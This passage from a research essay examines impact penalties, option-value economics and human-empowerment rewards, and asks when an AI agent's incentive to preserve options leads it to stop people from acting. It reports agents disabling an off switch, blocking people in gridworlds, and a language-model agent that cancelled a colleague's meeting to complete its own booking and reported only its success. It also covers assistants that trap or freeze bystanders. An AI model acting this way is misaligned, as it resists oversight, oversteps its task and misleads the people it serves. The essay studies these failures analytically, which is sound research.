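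Neither experiment shows whether the penalty gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. The agent needs to stay on to reach its goal, so it has a reason to disable the switch even without a penalty, and the unpenalized agent in Turner and colleagues' study did so. When a penalized agent does the same, the penalty may have encouraged it or may just have been too weak to stop it. The sushi and pallet grids don't have this problem, because the unpenalized agent had nothing to gain by interfering. A comparable test of the off switch would be to remove the task reward and check whether the penalized agent still disabled the switch.

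### What the gridworlds can't tell us

The people in these grids follow a fixed script. The diner eats the sushi if it arrives and otherwise does nothing. She can't take the dish back, complain, or switch the agent off. The experiments therefore don't show how an agent would behave if people could respond in these ways, as they could in a real restaurant. It might learn not to interfere because interference failed too often, or it might look for a way of interfering that the diner couldn't undo.

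The three studies also don't measure how strong the incentive is in practice. Interfering took no extra steps in one sushi grid and a few in the other. According to the calculations in the previous section, an agent might give up an entire task to prevent a lasting change, but none of the studies made blocking harder until the agent stopped doing it. Each grid also contained only one event to prevent, so we don't know whether an agent would lock the door when many people are about to come in.

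The agents also knew their worlds far better than a real robot could. The learning agents replayed the same few squares thousands of times, and the planning agents had perfect models. I think this weakens the evidence that inaction baselines work more than it weakens the evidence of interference. All three baselines need an estimate of what the agent can still reach or achieve, but only the inaction baselines also depend on knowing what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The 2019 studies got this from a perfect simulator. The 2020 study partly removed this advantage by having its agents estimate the effect of doing nothing from their own experience and assume that nothing would change in states where they hadn't tried it. The results were similar to those with an exact model, although this was still in tiny grids.

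The exact method in the 2020 study ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, and only the neural network could handle it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes existing impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. An office assistant that sees only a few inboxes and calendars can't observe that state.

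### Tests with language models

No 2025 or 2026 test of language-model agents appears to measure whether an impact penalty leads an agent to stop people from acting. One reason is that researchers rarely give these agents such a penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers penalized agents for making states unreachable, whereas work on language-model agents has mostly looked for side effects when evaluating finished systems.

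The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* couldn't detect interference. Its scoring program takes the starting state and replays only the agent's changes. No colleague moves a meeting while the agent is working, so the agent has nothing to prevent. The benchmark also couldn't distinguish the initial-state baseline from the initial inaction baseline, because the two are identical when only the agent changes anything.

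The closest recent evidence comes from *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on 268 tasks that needed something already in use. Most of the conflicts were over computing resources such as memory and network ports, and 20 were from daily life. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the existing task failed. For example, Qwen3.8-Max was asked to book a room for a client meeting of eight people and found that a recurring team meeting held the only suitable room. It cancelled the team meeting and reported only that the client meeting was booked and the invitations sent. Telling agents not to affect existing tasks made such interference less common but didn't prevent it.

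Xie and colleagues call some of this behaviour "deliberate interference", but it doesn't meet Krakovna and colleagues' definition of interference. Qwen3.8-Max cancelled the meeting because it needed the room for its task, not to keep the world as it was. An impact penalty would have discouraged the cancellation, even with the initial-state baseline, because the meeting was in the calendar when the agent started. To test for the incentive seen in the gridworlds, researchers would have to give an agent a penalty with that baseline, have someone else try to cancel a meeting that the agent's task didn't depend on, and see whether the agent tried to stop them.

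## When does option-value reasoning support stopping a person?

In the sushi and pallet grids, the designers had decided in advance that the agent shouldn't stop the person. But it can be right to stop someone. If a toddler is pulling a vase off a shelf, his parents would probably want a robot to hold on to the vase. Turner and colleagues favour an impact penalty because it keeps options open until the designers know better what they want, and this argument seems to apply equally to the toddler and the vase's owner. The argument has a longer history in economics, where its limits are easier to see.

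### Option value in economics

Weisbrod's *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* (1964) describes a privately owned park with a unique attraction, such as giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay and still can't cover the costs. Closing the park would be efficient if only current visitors valued it. But other people who might want to visit one day would pay something now to keep that possibility, and the owner has no way to charge them. If their payments would have covered the shortfall, society loses by the closure, even though some of them would never have visited.

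Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argue that such an option is worth much only when people are unsure whether they will want the good, cannot store it, have no good substitute for it, and would face a very high cost to bring it back. They also ask whether a project that destroys a natural area creates options of its own. Giving the vase to a friend does create options, since she can then do things with it that she couldn't do before.

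Like the woman with the vase, the park owner makes a decision that removes an option other people value. Weisbrod proposed a public subsidy, and only if the option was worth enough to cover the shortfall. He didn't propose forcing the owner to keep the park open.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed a different idea, which many economists call quasi-option value to avoid confusion with Weisbrod's. It is the value of what a decision-maker can learn by putting off an irreversible choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could become farmland. We know roughly what the crops would earn, but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic information.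 If we keep the forest for now, we can still convert it later, but we can't get it back once we've converted it.

Suppose the farmland would be worth 4 from next year, and the forest will turn out to be worth either 10 or 0, with equal odds. If we have to settle the matter today, we should keep the forest, for an average of 5. If we can wait until we know, we keep it when it is worth 10 and convert it when it is worth 0, for an average of 7. The option value is the difference, 2. In simplified notation, the general formula in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, is

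option value = E[max(keep, convert)] − max(E[keep], E[convert])

where "keep" and "convert" stand for the later benefits of each choice. The result is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it. Fisher stresses that waiting is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

A positive option value isn't enough to decide what to do. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) criticise another economist for confusing it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They point out that Arrow and Fisher counted irreversibility as a drawback to weigh against a project's other effects, not as a reason to rule the project out. Estimates of option value also vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which ordinary questions of valuation mattered considerably more than option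 value. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, people valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

In the forest model, the same decision-maker waits, learns and then chooses. But if a robot stops the owner from giving her vase away, the robot keeps its options while she loses a choice she was about to make.

### Correcting a reward function in rounds

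Turner and colleagues adapted this reasoning to AI in 2019 by treating the design of a reward function as a game with many rounds. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimizes it, the designers notice what went wrong and correct it, and the agent optimizes the new version. Over the whole game, the agent should minimize regret, which is the difference between the best reward it could have achieved and the reward it gets, both measured by the reward function that the designers should have written.

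If a factory robot paints vases the wrong colour, the designers can correct its reward function and the next vases will come out right, but the correction won't restore any expensive equipment the robot has broken. Neither the agent nor the designers know yet what the correct reward function is, but pursuing it probably requires some of the same equipment as many other goals. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals is therefore likely to stay able to pursue the correct one. Krakovna and colleagues argued similarly in 2020 that people may want the agent to do other tasks later in the same surroundings.

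Turner and colleagues added that the designers must remain able to make the correction, so an agent that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown defeats the purpose even if it keeps all its abilities. They also listed not impeding the workers as one of the properties that help keep regret low. But preserving the agent's abilities doesn't by itself ensure that it won't impede the workers, and their agent with the initial-state baseline blocked the pallet.

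### The delayed-specification theorem

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) puts the argument in mathematical form using an assistance game, a model in which a human and an AI assistant both try to maximize the same reward function but only the human knows what it is. In the paper's delayed-specification version, the human announces the complete reward function at a random time t. Until then, the assistant knows only how likely each possible reward function is and cannot learn more.

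Their Theorem 2.7 gives the assistant's expected return as the sum of two terms:

(1 − γ) · E[Σᵢ γⁱ · R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ)]

The sum runs from step 0 to step t. R̄(s) is the reward of state s, averaged over all the reward functions that the assistant thinks possible, and the factor 1 − γ rescales the total to the size of one step's reward. POWER is the assistant's average ability to pursue those reward functions from a given state:

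POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

V_R(s) is the most reward the assistant could get from s onwards if R were the true reward function. Subtracting R(s) removes the current step's reward, which the assistant can no longer change.

In the proof, the assistant can't tell the possible reward functions apart before time t, so its expected reward until then depends only on their average. From time t, it knows the true reward function and can earn V_R(sₜ). Averaging V_R(sₜ) over the possible reward functions and separating out the reward for step t gives the two terms.

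The first term rewards the assistant for doing what the designers probably want now, and the second for still being able to do what they turn out to want. The balance depends on how soon the correction comes. Turner and colleagues show in the 2022 paper that if it comes with a fixed probability p at each step, the assistant should maximize

(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V_R(s)]

at each step, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. If γ is 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a value of 100. At p = 0.01, future ability therefore counts about as much as present reward, and at p = 0.001 about a tenth as much. If the correction never comes, the assistant can do no better than maximize R̄.

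The theorem assumes a finite number of states, all visible to the assistant, and rewards that depend only on the state. More importantly here, it assumes that the human never acts on the world. Turner and colleagues call her actions communicative, meaning that they don't affect which state comes next. She can announce the reward function or do nothing, but she can't, for example, take a vase home.

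The model allows for chance events, so we could still include the vase's owner by treating her as part of the environment, like the wind. Like the initial-state penalty, POWER depends only on the state, so it falls by the same amount whether the assistant dropped the vase or the owner carried it away. If keeping the vase in the room raises the sum of the two terms, the best policy is to stop her. So the argument for preserving options, by itself, applies equally to damage the agent does and losses other people cause.

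Treating a person like the wind ignores that the assistant could learn what she wants from her actions and that it may depend on her for correction. In the model, the rules by which the world changes can't depend on the true reward function, so she takes the vase equally often whether or not she will want it later, and the assistant learns nothing about what she wants from seeing her take it. The time of the announcement also doesn't depend on the assistant's actions, so an assistant that locks her out of the room still gets its correction on schedule. Turner and colleagues warn that in practice an agent that shares an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it, and that it may not be a good idea for such an agent to maximize its own POWER.

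The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. Turner and colleagues rewrite their solution as an impact penalty by subtracting the assistant's future ability from what it would have been under some other policy, such as doing nothing. But the assistant can't change that reference value, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, just as the starting state didn't for relative reachability without truncation. They say that choosing a baseline remains "more of an art than a science".

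They also tested the theory in two of their 2019 grids, with a correction at step 10 and 1,000 random reward functions in place of the true one. An agent with the attainable utility penalty did better than an unpenalized agent on 78% of the reward functions in the grid where the agent could push a crate into a corner, but on only 49% in the grid where it could bump into a walking person. They were unsure why the results differed. They didn't use the pallet grid, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether an agent does better by stopping people.

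### Giving the vase away

Whether the agent should block the owner can depend on what it infers from her act. Suppose that giving the vase to a friend is worth 3 points and that the owner can only do it today. With probability 0.4 she will need the vase later, and having it then will be worth 10. Assume for now that blocking her has no downside except the lost gift. If q is the agent's probability that she will need the vase, blocking her is worth 10q on average, which is more than 3 when q is above 0.3. An agent that uses the prior probability of 0.4, without updating on her act, therefore blocks her.

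But the owner probably knows more than the agent about what she will need. Suppose she always gives the vase away if she won't need it, and gives it away by mistake with probability e if she will. When the agent sees her about to give it away, it should update its estimate by Bayes' rule to

q = 0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6)

| Owner's error rate, e | Probability that she will need the vase, q | Average value of blocking | Average value of letting her |
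|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.64 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 3 |

If the owner makes this mistake a quarter of the time, the agent should leave her alone. Blocking her is better only if e is above about 0.64. The last row, where e = 1, corresponds to treating her like the wind, because she gives the vase away just as often when she will need it as when she won't.

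We can also compare two fixed policies over many such occasions. An agent that always keeps the vase in the room earns 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. An agent that never interferes earns 3 whenever she gives the vase away, and 10 whenever she will need it and keeps it:

3 · (0.6 + 0.4e) + 10 · 0.4 · (1 − e) = 5.8 − 2.8e

At e = 0.25, the second agent earns 5.1. It benefits from her knowledge, because she tends to keep the vase when she will need it.

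However, option-value reasoning can always support stopping the owner if the possible loss is large enough, because even a careful adult makes some mistakes. Suppose having the vase when she needs it is worth 100 points instead of 10. Blocking her then gives a higher expected score if she makes the mistake more than about 5% of the time. Any right she has against being stopped must therefore rest on something other than option value.

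### If the gift can wait

This first version of the example involves no option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. The owner can give the vase away only today. If she keeps it, she is betting that she will need it, and nothing she learns later could change what she does with it.

Suppose instead that she could still give the vase away next week, when it will be worth 2 because the friend's birthday has passed. By then she will know whether she needs it. Delaying her now earns

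10q + 2(1 − q)

on average, which is more than 3 if q is above 0.125. At e = 0.25, q is about 0.143 and delaying her earns about 3.14. So the agent should leave her alone if blocking her would end the matter, but the same numbers favour holding her up for a week.

The gain from the delay is only about 0.14 points, though. If the owner's annoyance or inconvenience at being held up outweighs that, the agent should let her go ahead. It could also ask her whether she might need the vase next week. Asking gives her much of the benefit of waiting, since she can think again before acting, and leaves the decision with her.

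### When stopping someone is justified

We can now state when the argument supports stopping a person. Let v be the value of having the vase if someone needs it, and b the benefit of what the person is about to do. Let ρ be the probability that whoever decides later will learn what is wanted and still be able to act on it, and let c be everything else that blocking costs. If the person's plan can't wait, blocking pays if

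ρ · q · v > b + c

The formula assumes that the loss would be irreversible. Suppose instead that the friend would return the vase on request, and that getting it back would lose 2 points. Letting the owner give it away then has an expected loss of only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, even if the agent learns nothing about her needs from her act. This is well below the 3 points the gift is worth, so the agent has no good reason to stop her when it can get the vase back later.

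Option-value reasoning also supports stopping a person only if useful information is still to come. In the original example with e = 1, blocking earns 4 if the later decision is sure to be right. If ρ is 0.7, it earns only 2.8, less than the gift. If nobody will ever find out whether she needs the vase, option value gives no reason to keep it.

Blocking an action can prevent people from learning whether it was worth taking. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where people learn the facts whether or not anyone develops the land, from dependent learning, where they learn them only by developing it. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. If information comes only from acting, the case for acting now is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common in environmental decisions,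 where scientists can study a forest without cutting it down. But people often discover what they want by trying things. The owner may not know whether she will miss the vase until she gives it away, and an agent that never lets anyone give anything away will learn little about which things people are happy to part with.

The formula supports blocking only if q is also high, meaning the person's act is weak evidence of what people want, and b and c are small. The term c includes the loss of the person's trust in the robot and of the designers' ability to correct it. If c is 2 in the original example, blocking isn't worthwhile even at e = 1, because it gains 4 points and loses 5. If the person being blocked is also the one who would have corrected the robot, blocking her lowers ρ as well.

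The toddler case meets all these conditions. A smashed vase can't be restored, and his parents will soon be back to say what they want. He would pull the vase down whether or not they needed it, so e is close to 1. If the robot holds the vase in place, he loses only a moment's entertainment, and his parents can still switch the robot off. The same conditions don't justify locking him out of the room all day, because he would lose much more and the vase would be little safer.

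The owner's case meets few of these conditions. Her gift may be irreversible, but she is the person most likely to know whether she will need the vase, and she loses 3 points if the robot stops her. She is also the person who would tell the robot that it had misunderstood her. The case against stopping the hungry diner in the sushi grid is even clearer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, but the diner's hunger is good evidence that it should be eaten, and nothing anyone learns later would make it worth keeping.

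A colleague acting on a mistaken instruction is harder to judge. Suppose a manager asks him to throw out a cracked vase but names the wrong shelf, and he is now carrying the good vase to the bin. He is a careful adult, but his care goes into following the message. If the message is wrong, he would throw the vase out whether or not its owner needed it. Let m be the agent's probability that the message is wrong, and suppose the error rate is otherwise 0.25. The overall error rate is then

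e = m + 0.25 · (1 − m)

With the original numbers, this passes the threshold of 0.64 when m is above about 0.52, so the robot should stop him by force only if it thinks the message is more likely wrong than right. It should tell him at a much lower probability, because telling him has almost no downside and he doesn't want to throw out the wrong vase.

An initial-state penalty would make the robot treat these people alike. To distinguish the toddler from the owner, the robot would need estimates of e, b, c and ρ, none of which appear in the penalty.

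### Was the world in good order to begin with?

Designers could defend the initial-state baseline by saying that the starting state is evidence of what people want. For example, someone put the vase on the table and left it there. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea into an algorithm. The paper starts from the observation that when a robot begins work in a place where people have been acting, the state of that place is "already optimized for what humans want".

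Their robot sees only the starting state s₀ and asks which reward function would best explain it. For each candidate θ, it considers every course of action that a person, Alice, could have taken before the robot arrived, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀

Alice usually chooses the better action, but she chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good. If she had not cared about a vase in the middle of the room, she would quite likely have broken it by now, so the intact vase is evidence that she cares about it. A carpet would look the same whether or not she had walked on it, so the robot learns little about whether she likes carpets.

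Shah and colleagues compared their robot with one that is penalized for any difference from the features of the starting state, a simple form of initial-state baseline. In one of their grids, a toy train runs around a track. The penalized robot immediately broke the train to keep it in its starting position. Their own robot inferred that Alice didn't want the train broken and didn't care where it was on the track, so it left the train alone.

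The starting state is evidence only about things that people could have changed. In another grid, the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken, so finding it intact was no evidence of her wishes. The robot that relied on inference broke it, while the robots with impact penalties went around it. The robot that broke it knew where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues note that a robot unsure of this would also consider pasts in which she could have broken the vase. They gave their robot exact knowledge of how its world worked and a hand-written list of features, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

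If the starting state is evidence of what people want because they brought it about, what they do next is evidence for the same reason. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as a choice people made among possible states, and a robot can learn from it as it can from a human's choice to reward or punish. The vase on the table at noon shows that its owner was content to have it there until then. When she picks it up at five past twelve, she makes a more recent and more specific choice. An agent with the initial-state baseline uses her earlier choice as evidence but penalizes the change she makes with the later one.

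The assumption fails most clearly when people have arranged things to change them soon. Dinner is on the table because someone is about to eat it, and a vase wrapped in newspaper is by the front door because someone is about to take it away. In both cases the starting state is good evidence of what people want, but they want it to be temporary. The assumption can also fail because nobody has fixed a problem yet, or because the person who arranged the room has since moved out.

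Replacing the penalty with an inferred reward doesn't entirely remove the preference for the starting state. Shah and colleagues point out that s₀ will probably have the highest inferred reward, because the method assumes that Alice was trying to get there. A robot that starts in s₀ and has no other instructions would then tend to do nothing. To avoid this, it would have to keep learning from what Alice does after the robot arrives.

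### Options exist to be used

An objection to the whole approach is that people keep options open so they can use some of them later. A person who never puts flowers in the vase, takes it anywhere or gives it away keeps all of those options but gains nothing from them. An agent that stops every irreversible use may therefore prevent the benefits that made the options worth keeping.

One of Shah and colleagues' grids illustrates this. In it, the toy train stops after ten steps unless someone puts in a new battery, and nobody restocks the batteries. There were two batteries before Alice acted and only one when the robot starts. Their robot infers from the missing battery and the running train that she wants the train to keep running, so it puts in the last battery when the train needs it. The robots with impact penalties treat using up the last battery as a side effect. When their task reward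 doesn't mention the train, they let it run down with a battery still available.

The models behind the option-value argument partly support the objection. In the forest example, the decision-maker waits only until the second period, then picks whichever use has turned out better. In the delayed-specification theorem, POWER has value only because the assistant will use its abilities once it knows the true reward function.

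Option-value reasoning can also support using up an option immediately. Suppose again that the gift is worth 3 today and 2 next week, and that the owner has a 0.1 probability of needing the vase, in which case keeping it is worth 10. Waiting until next week to decide earns 10 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 on average. If she had to decide today what to do next week, she would expect only 2, so learning in the meantime is worth 0.8. Despite this positive option value, she should give the vase away today, because doing so earns 3 rather than 2.8.

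Defenders of the penalty can reply that an irreversible use may still be premature. Fisher shows that Arrow and Fisher's analysis is formally equivalent to a later theory of investment, in which a firm that can build a factory now or next year is like the holder of a share option. The holder wants to use the option eventually, but can lose money by using it too early. Similarly, the owner may give her vase away on Monday and learn on Tuesday that her sister had hoped to have it.

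This reply is correct, but it justifies much less interference than the penalty would cause. To judge that a use is premature, the agent needs some idea of what the owner is about to learn and how much she would lose by waiting. If the agent knows about the sister, it can simply mention her, and if it doesn't, it has no particular reason to think Tuesday will be a better day than Monday. A delay justified this way also has to end when the information arrives, but the initial-state penalty has no such end date. If the owner speaks to her sister and still decides on Tuesday to give the vase to her friend, the agent will have the same reason to stop her as it had on Monday.

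## Does it help to protect the human's options instead of the agent's?

Options are worth keeping open because people may want them later, but relative reachability and attainable utility count only what the agent could do. Suppose the owner puts her vase in a cupboard that locks when it closes, and she has the only key. She can take the vase out whenever she likes, but the robot can't. If the vase has three possible places (its shelf, another shelf and the cupboard), undiscounted relative reachability measured from the first shelf gives a penalty of 2/3, the same as for the permanently lost vase in the earlier example. Conversely, if the robot puts the vase on a high shelf that only the robot can reach, the penalty is zero, although the owner can no longer use the vase.

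An obvious fix is to count what the owner could do, by replacing the robot's reachability, R(s; x), with the owner's in the formula for relative reachability. The penalty for the locked cupboard then falls to zero, and the high shelf gets a penalty.

Most research on this idea rewards an agent for giving people more options instead of penalizing it for taking options away. The two approaches are more similar than they seem, because the link described earlier between an untruncated initial-state penalty and a reward for options holds whether the options belong to the agent or to people.

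### Empowerment

Researchers often measure options by empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It is the most information that an actor's actions can carry about the future state of the world:

E(s) = max over p of I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state that follows them, and p gives the odds with which the actor picks each sequence. I is the mutual information, which is a difference between two entropies:

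I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is how uncertain the final state is to someone who doesn't know what the actor will do, and the second is how uncertain it remains once they know.

Suppose the owner can leave her vase where it is, move it or give it away, and each of these is certain to work. Her empowerment is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If someone has glued the vase to the shelf, her empowerment is zero. It is also zero if a toddler will put the vase in a random place whatever the owner does, because the future is then uncertain but her actions carry no information about it. Only the state after T steps counts, so a choice that takes longer to carry out adds nothing.

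Maximizing the agent's own empowerment would encourage interference. Penalizing a fall in empowerment has a different defect. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that the total can stay the same while the options that make it up change. In the sushi grid, the agent could take the dish off the belt and put a vase there instead. The vase would break at the end of the belt, but the sushi would survive, so the agent might be able to reach as many states as before, in which case it would get no penalty for destroying the vase. Truncated relative reachability does penalize this swap, because it ignores gains in reachability.

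Measuring the owner's empowerment instead of the agent's doesn't solve the problem of swaps. If a robot breaks her vase and leaves her a teapot, her empowerment, in bits, may be the same as before.

### Assistants that give people more options

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human

The weight c plays the same role as β in an impact penalty. In one test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she wanted to go. With the empowerment reward, she reached her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer her goal from two candidates got her there faster, in about 2.6 steps, when one of them was correct. When neither was correct, she succeeded in only 55% of trials, because the assistant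 sometimes put a block on the square she wanted.

Du and colleagues also tested a software copilot with 20 people playing a difficult spacecraft-landing game. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the researchers instead simulated random thruster firings and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the empowerment term. *AvE* therefore gives good evidence that a reward for human options can help people whose goals the assistant doesn't know.

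Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals directly. Their measure of a person's power is

W(s) = log₂ X(s), where X(s) = Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over possible goals g, and V(s, g) is the probability that she would achieve g if she tried, given her own mistakes and what the robot will do. The exponent ζ is set to 2 so that reliable choices count for more. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, X is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so her power is 0 bits.

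Because V allows for mistakes, a robot that maximizes this measure won't offer a person more choices than she can handle. In the test grid, a locked door stood between a person and most of the cells. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way, without knowing which cell she wanted to reach.

More recently, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2026) applied the idea to language models by fine-tuning an assistant on human-written text. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

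These results show that the approach can be helpful, but not whether it leads to interference. In both grids, the person could not permanently give up an option, so the assistant had nothing to stop her from doing. To see whether the incentive to interfere returns, we need cases in which a person changes the world herself.

### The owner moves her vase

Basing the penalty on the owner's options instead of the robot's removes nearly all of the robot's reason to stop her from moving her vase to the locked cupboard. With a reachability discount of 0.9, the penalty falls from 0.633 to 0.033 per step, the same as for a move to the other shelf in the earlier example.

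This assumes that she knows where the vase is. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, show why that matters with a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal before a person comes in to fetch something. The person can't see into closed cupboards. A robot that ignored her put all the dishes and utensils in the nearer cupboard, and she needed seven extra steps to find the dishes. In another version, she looked in only one cupboard and never found them. A robot whose reward included her expected success, given what she knew, took four extra steps to put everything back.

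A robot that considered the human's success but assumed she could see everything still made serious mistakes. It knocked over a wet-floor sign, and she slipped.

A penalty that takes her knowledge into account also improves on one based only on where things are, because it can distinguish some of her actions from the robot's. If she moves the vase to another cupboard, she knows where to find it, but if the robot moves it there while she is out, she may look in the wrong place. The penalty should be larger when the robot moves it, even though the vase ends up in the same spot.

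### The owner gives her vase away

If the owner permanently gives her vase to a friend, she loses options too. The undiscounted relative reachability penalty is still 2/3 when we compute it from her abilities instead of the robot's, and her empowerment over the vase falls from 1.58 bits to zero. The robot therefore has as much reason to stop her as before.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, write that perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment is that a person may have a goal whose pursuit limits her ability to pursue others. Du and colleagues may have seen an example. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing. They attribute this to an excessive priority on stability. But landing also leaves the craft with fewer places to go, and random thruster firings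 probably scatter a hovering craft more widely than one on the ground.

Counting the friend's options as well can remove the robot's incentive to prevent the gift. If she gains the 1.58 bits that the owner loses, the total doesn't change. But this doesn't help the hungry diner, because once he has eaten the sushi, nobody else can do anything with it.

Designers could also reward the agent for what people get instead of what they could get. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) give the agent a share of other people's expected reward, weighted by "caring coefficients". One version lowers the agent's reward if others can still expect less reward than they could in the starting state. In the paper's set-up, the others act only after the agent has finished. If the diner could eat while the agent was working, this version would again give the agent a reason to stop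 the diner, because a person who has just eaten has less reward left to expect than one who is about to eat.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues have a second version for people and agents who act at the same time. The agent receives a share of each reward when the other person does, so it is rewarded when the diner eats. This removes the incentive to stop him. However, the agent now needs an estimate of how likely he is to want the sushi, whereas counting options was attractive because it didn't require information about what people want. They leave open how the agent would get this estimate.

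### One person's act limits another's options

Suppose the owner shares her flat, and her flatmate sometimes borrows the vase. When she locks it in the cupboard, he can no longer borrow it. If the penalty counts his options as well as hers, the robot may have a reason to stop her, depending on how the designers combine the two people's options.

Suppose she locks the cupboard. Her options increase from four to six, since nobody else can now move the vase, and his decrease from three to two. The table compares three ways of combining the two people's numbers of options, X₁ and X₂. Heitzig and Potham's measure is simplified here to −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂), which doesn't affect whether the state before or after locking scores higher.

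| What the robot maximizes | Before | After | Reason to stop her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of options | 7 | 8 | no |
| Total bits | 3.58 | 3.58 | no |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure | −0.58 | −0.67 | yes |

Heitzig and Potham chose their formula so that a robot wouldn't concentrate power among a few people. In particular, it protects a person's last choice, because going from two options to one lowers the score by 1/2, and no gain to someone who already has two or more options can raise it by more than that. This is a good safeguard when the robot would take away the choice, but the formula counts the loss equally when another person would. If the flatmate had only two options and the owner's act removed one, the robot would have a reason to stop the owner, however much she gained. None of the three formulas takes into account that she owns the vase.

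*Be Considerate* gives an example in which an agent does obstruct another to benefit a third. Three agents are heading for an exit, and the second has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. When the first agent's caring coefficient for the garden's owner is 1, the first agent walks around the garden. When the coefficient is 10, it also builds a fence, losing 50 points and forcing the third agent to take the longer route.

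At a coefficient of 1, protecting the garden from the third agent is worth 20 points to the first agent, less than the points it loses by building the fence. At a coefficient of 10, the protection is worth 200 points. Building the fence becomes worthwhile slightly above 2.5, so whether the third agent can use the short path depends on the coefficient the designers chose.

If designers avoid this comparison by counting only one person's options, other people can lose theirs. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, trained assistants to maximize one user's empowerment in small grids that also contained a bystander. They generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant. Some assistants stayed on the bystander's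 goal, and others moved boxes to make a narrow passage and stood in it.

These percentages can include cases where the assistant did not interfere. An assistant that acts at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, so by comparison, an assistant that leaves her trapped can count as having disempowered her. Yang and colleagues found this in some layouts, where the bystander began behind a box in a corner and the assistant never moved the box.

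One kind of assistant could also freeze the bystander for a few steps. This assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts when it maximized the user's empowerment, compared with 96% when it inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander repeatedly when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-maximizing assistant froze her less often because its calculations assumed that she would move at random, which would mean that its restraint had nothing to do with her interests.

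Yang and colleagues then tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less of what he wanted. They note that nothing in the problem determines the right weights.

### The freedom to give something up

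The best defense of this approach is that giving the vase away is one of the owner's options, so a robot that always stops her takes that option from her. Heitzig and Potham use this argument to explain why their robot would obey a command to do something irreversible. It might first ask her to confirm, because she may have made a mistake and because she keeps the choice while it waits. But it would eventually obey, since otherwise she would never have had the choice. In a minimal model where the command is wrong 10% of the time, their robot asks twice and then obeys.

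The reply works if the robot considers only her present options. She has three options (1.58 bits) if the robot would let her give the vase away, and two (1 bit) if it would always stop her. The robot in the minimal model considers only her present options because Heitzig and Potham set its discount factor to zero.

A robot that also values her future options has to take into account that she will have none over the vase once she has given it away. Let p be the probability that she gives it away at each step, provided the robot allows it, and let the robot's discount factor γ be 0.99. Her total discounted empowerment is

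if the robot allows it: 1.58 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

if the robot always stops her: 1 / (1 − γ) = 100

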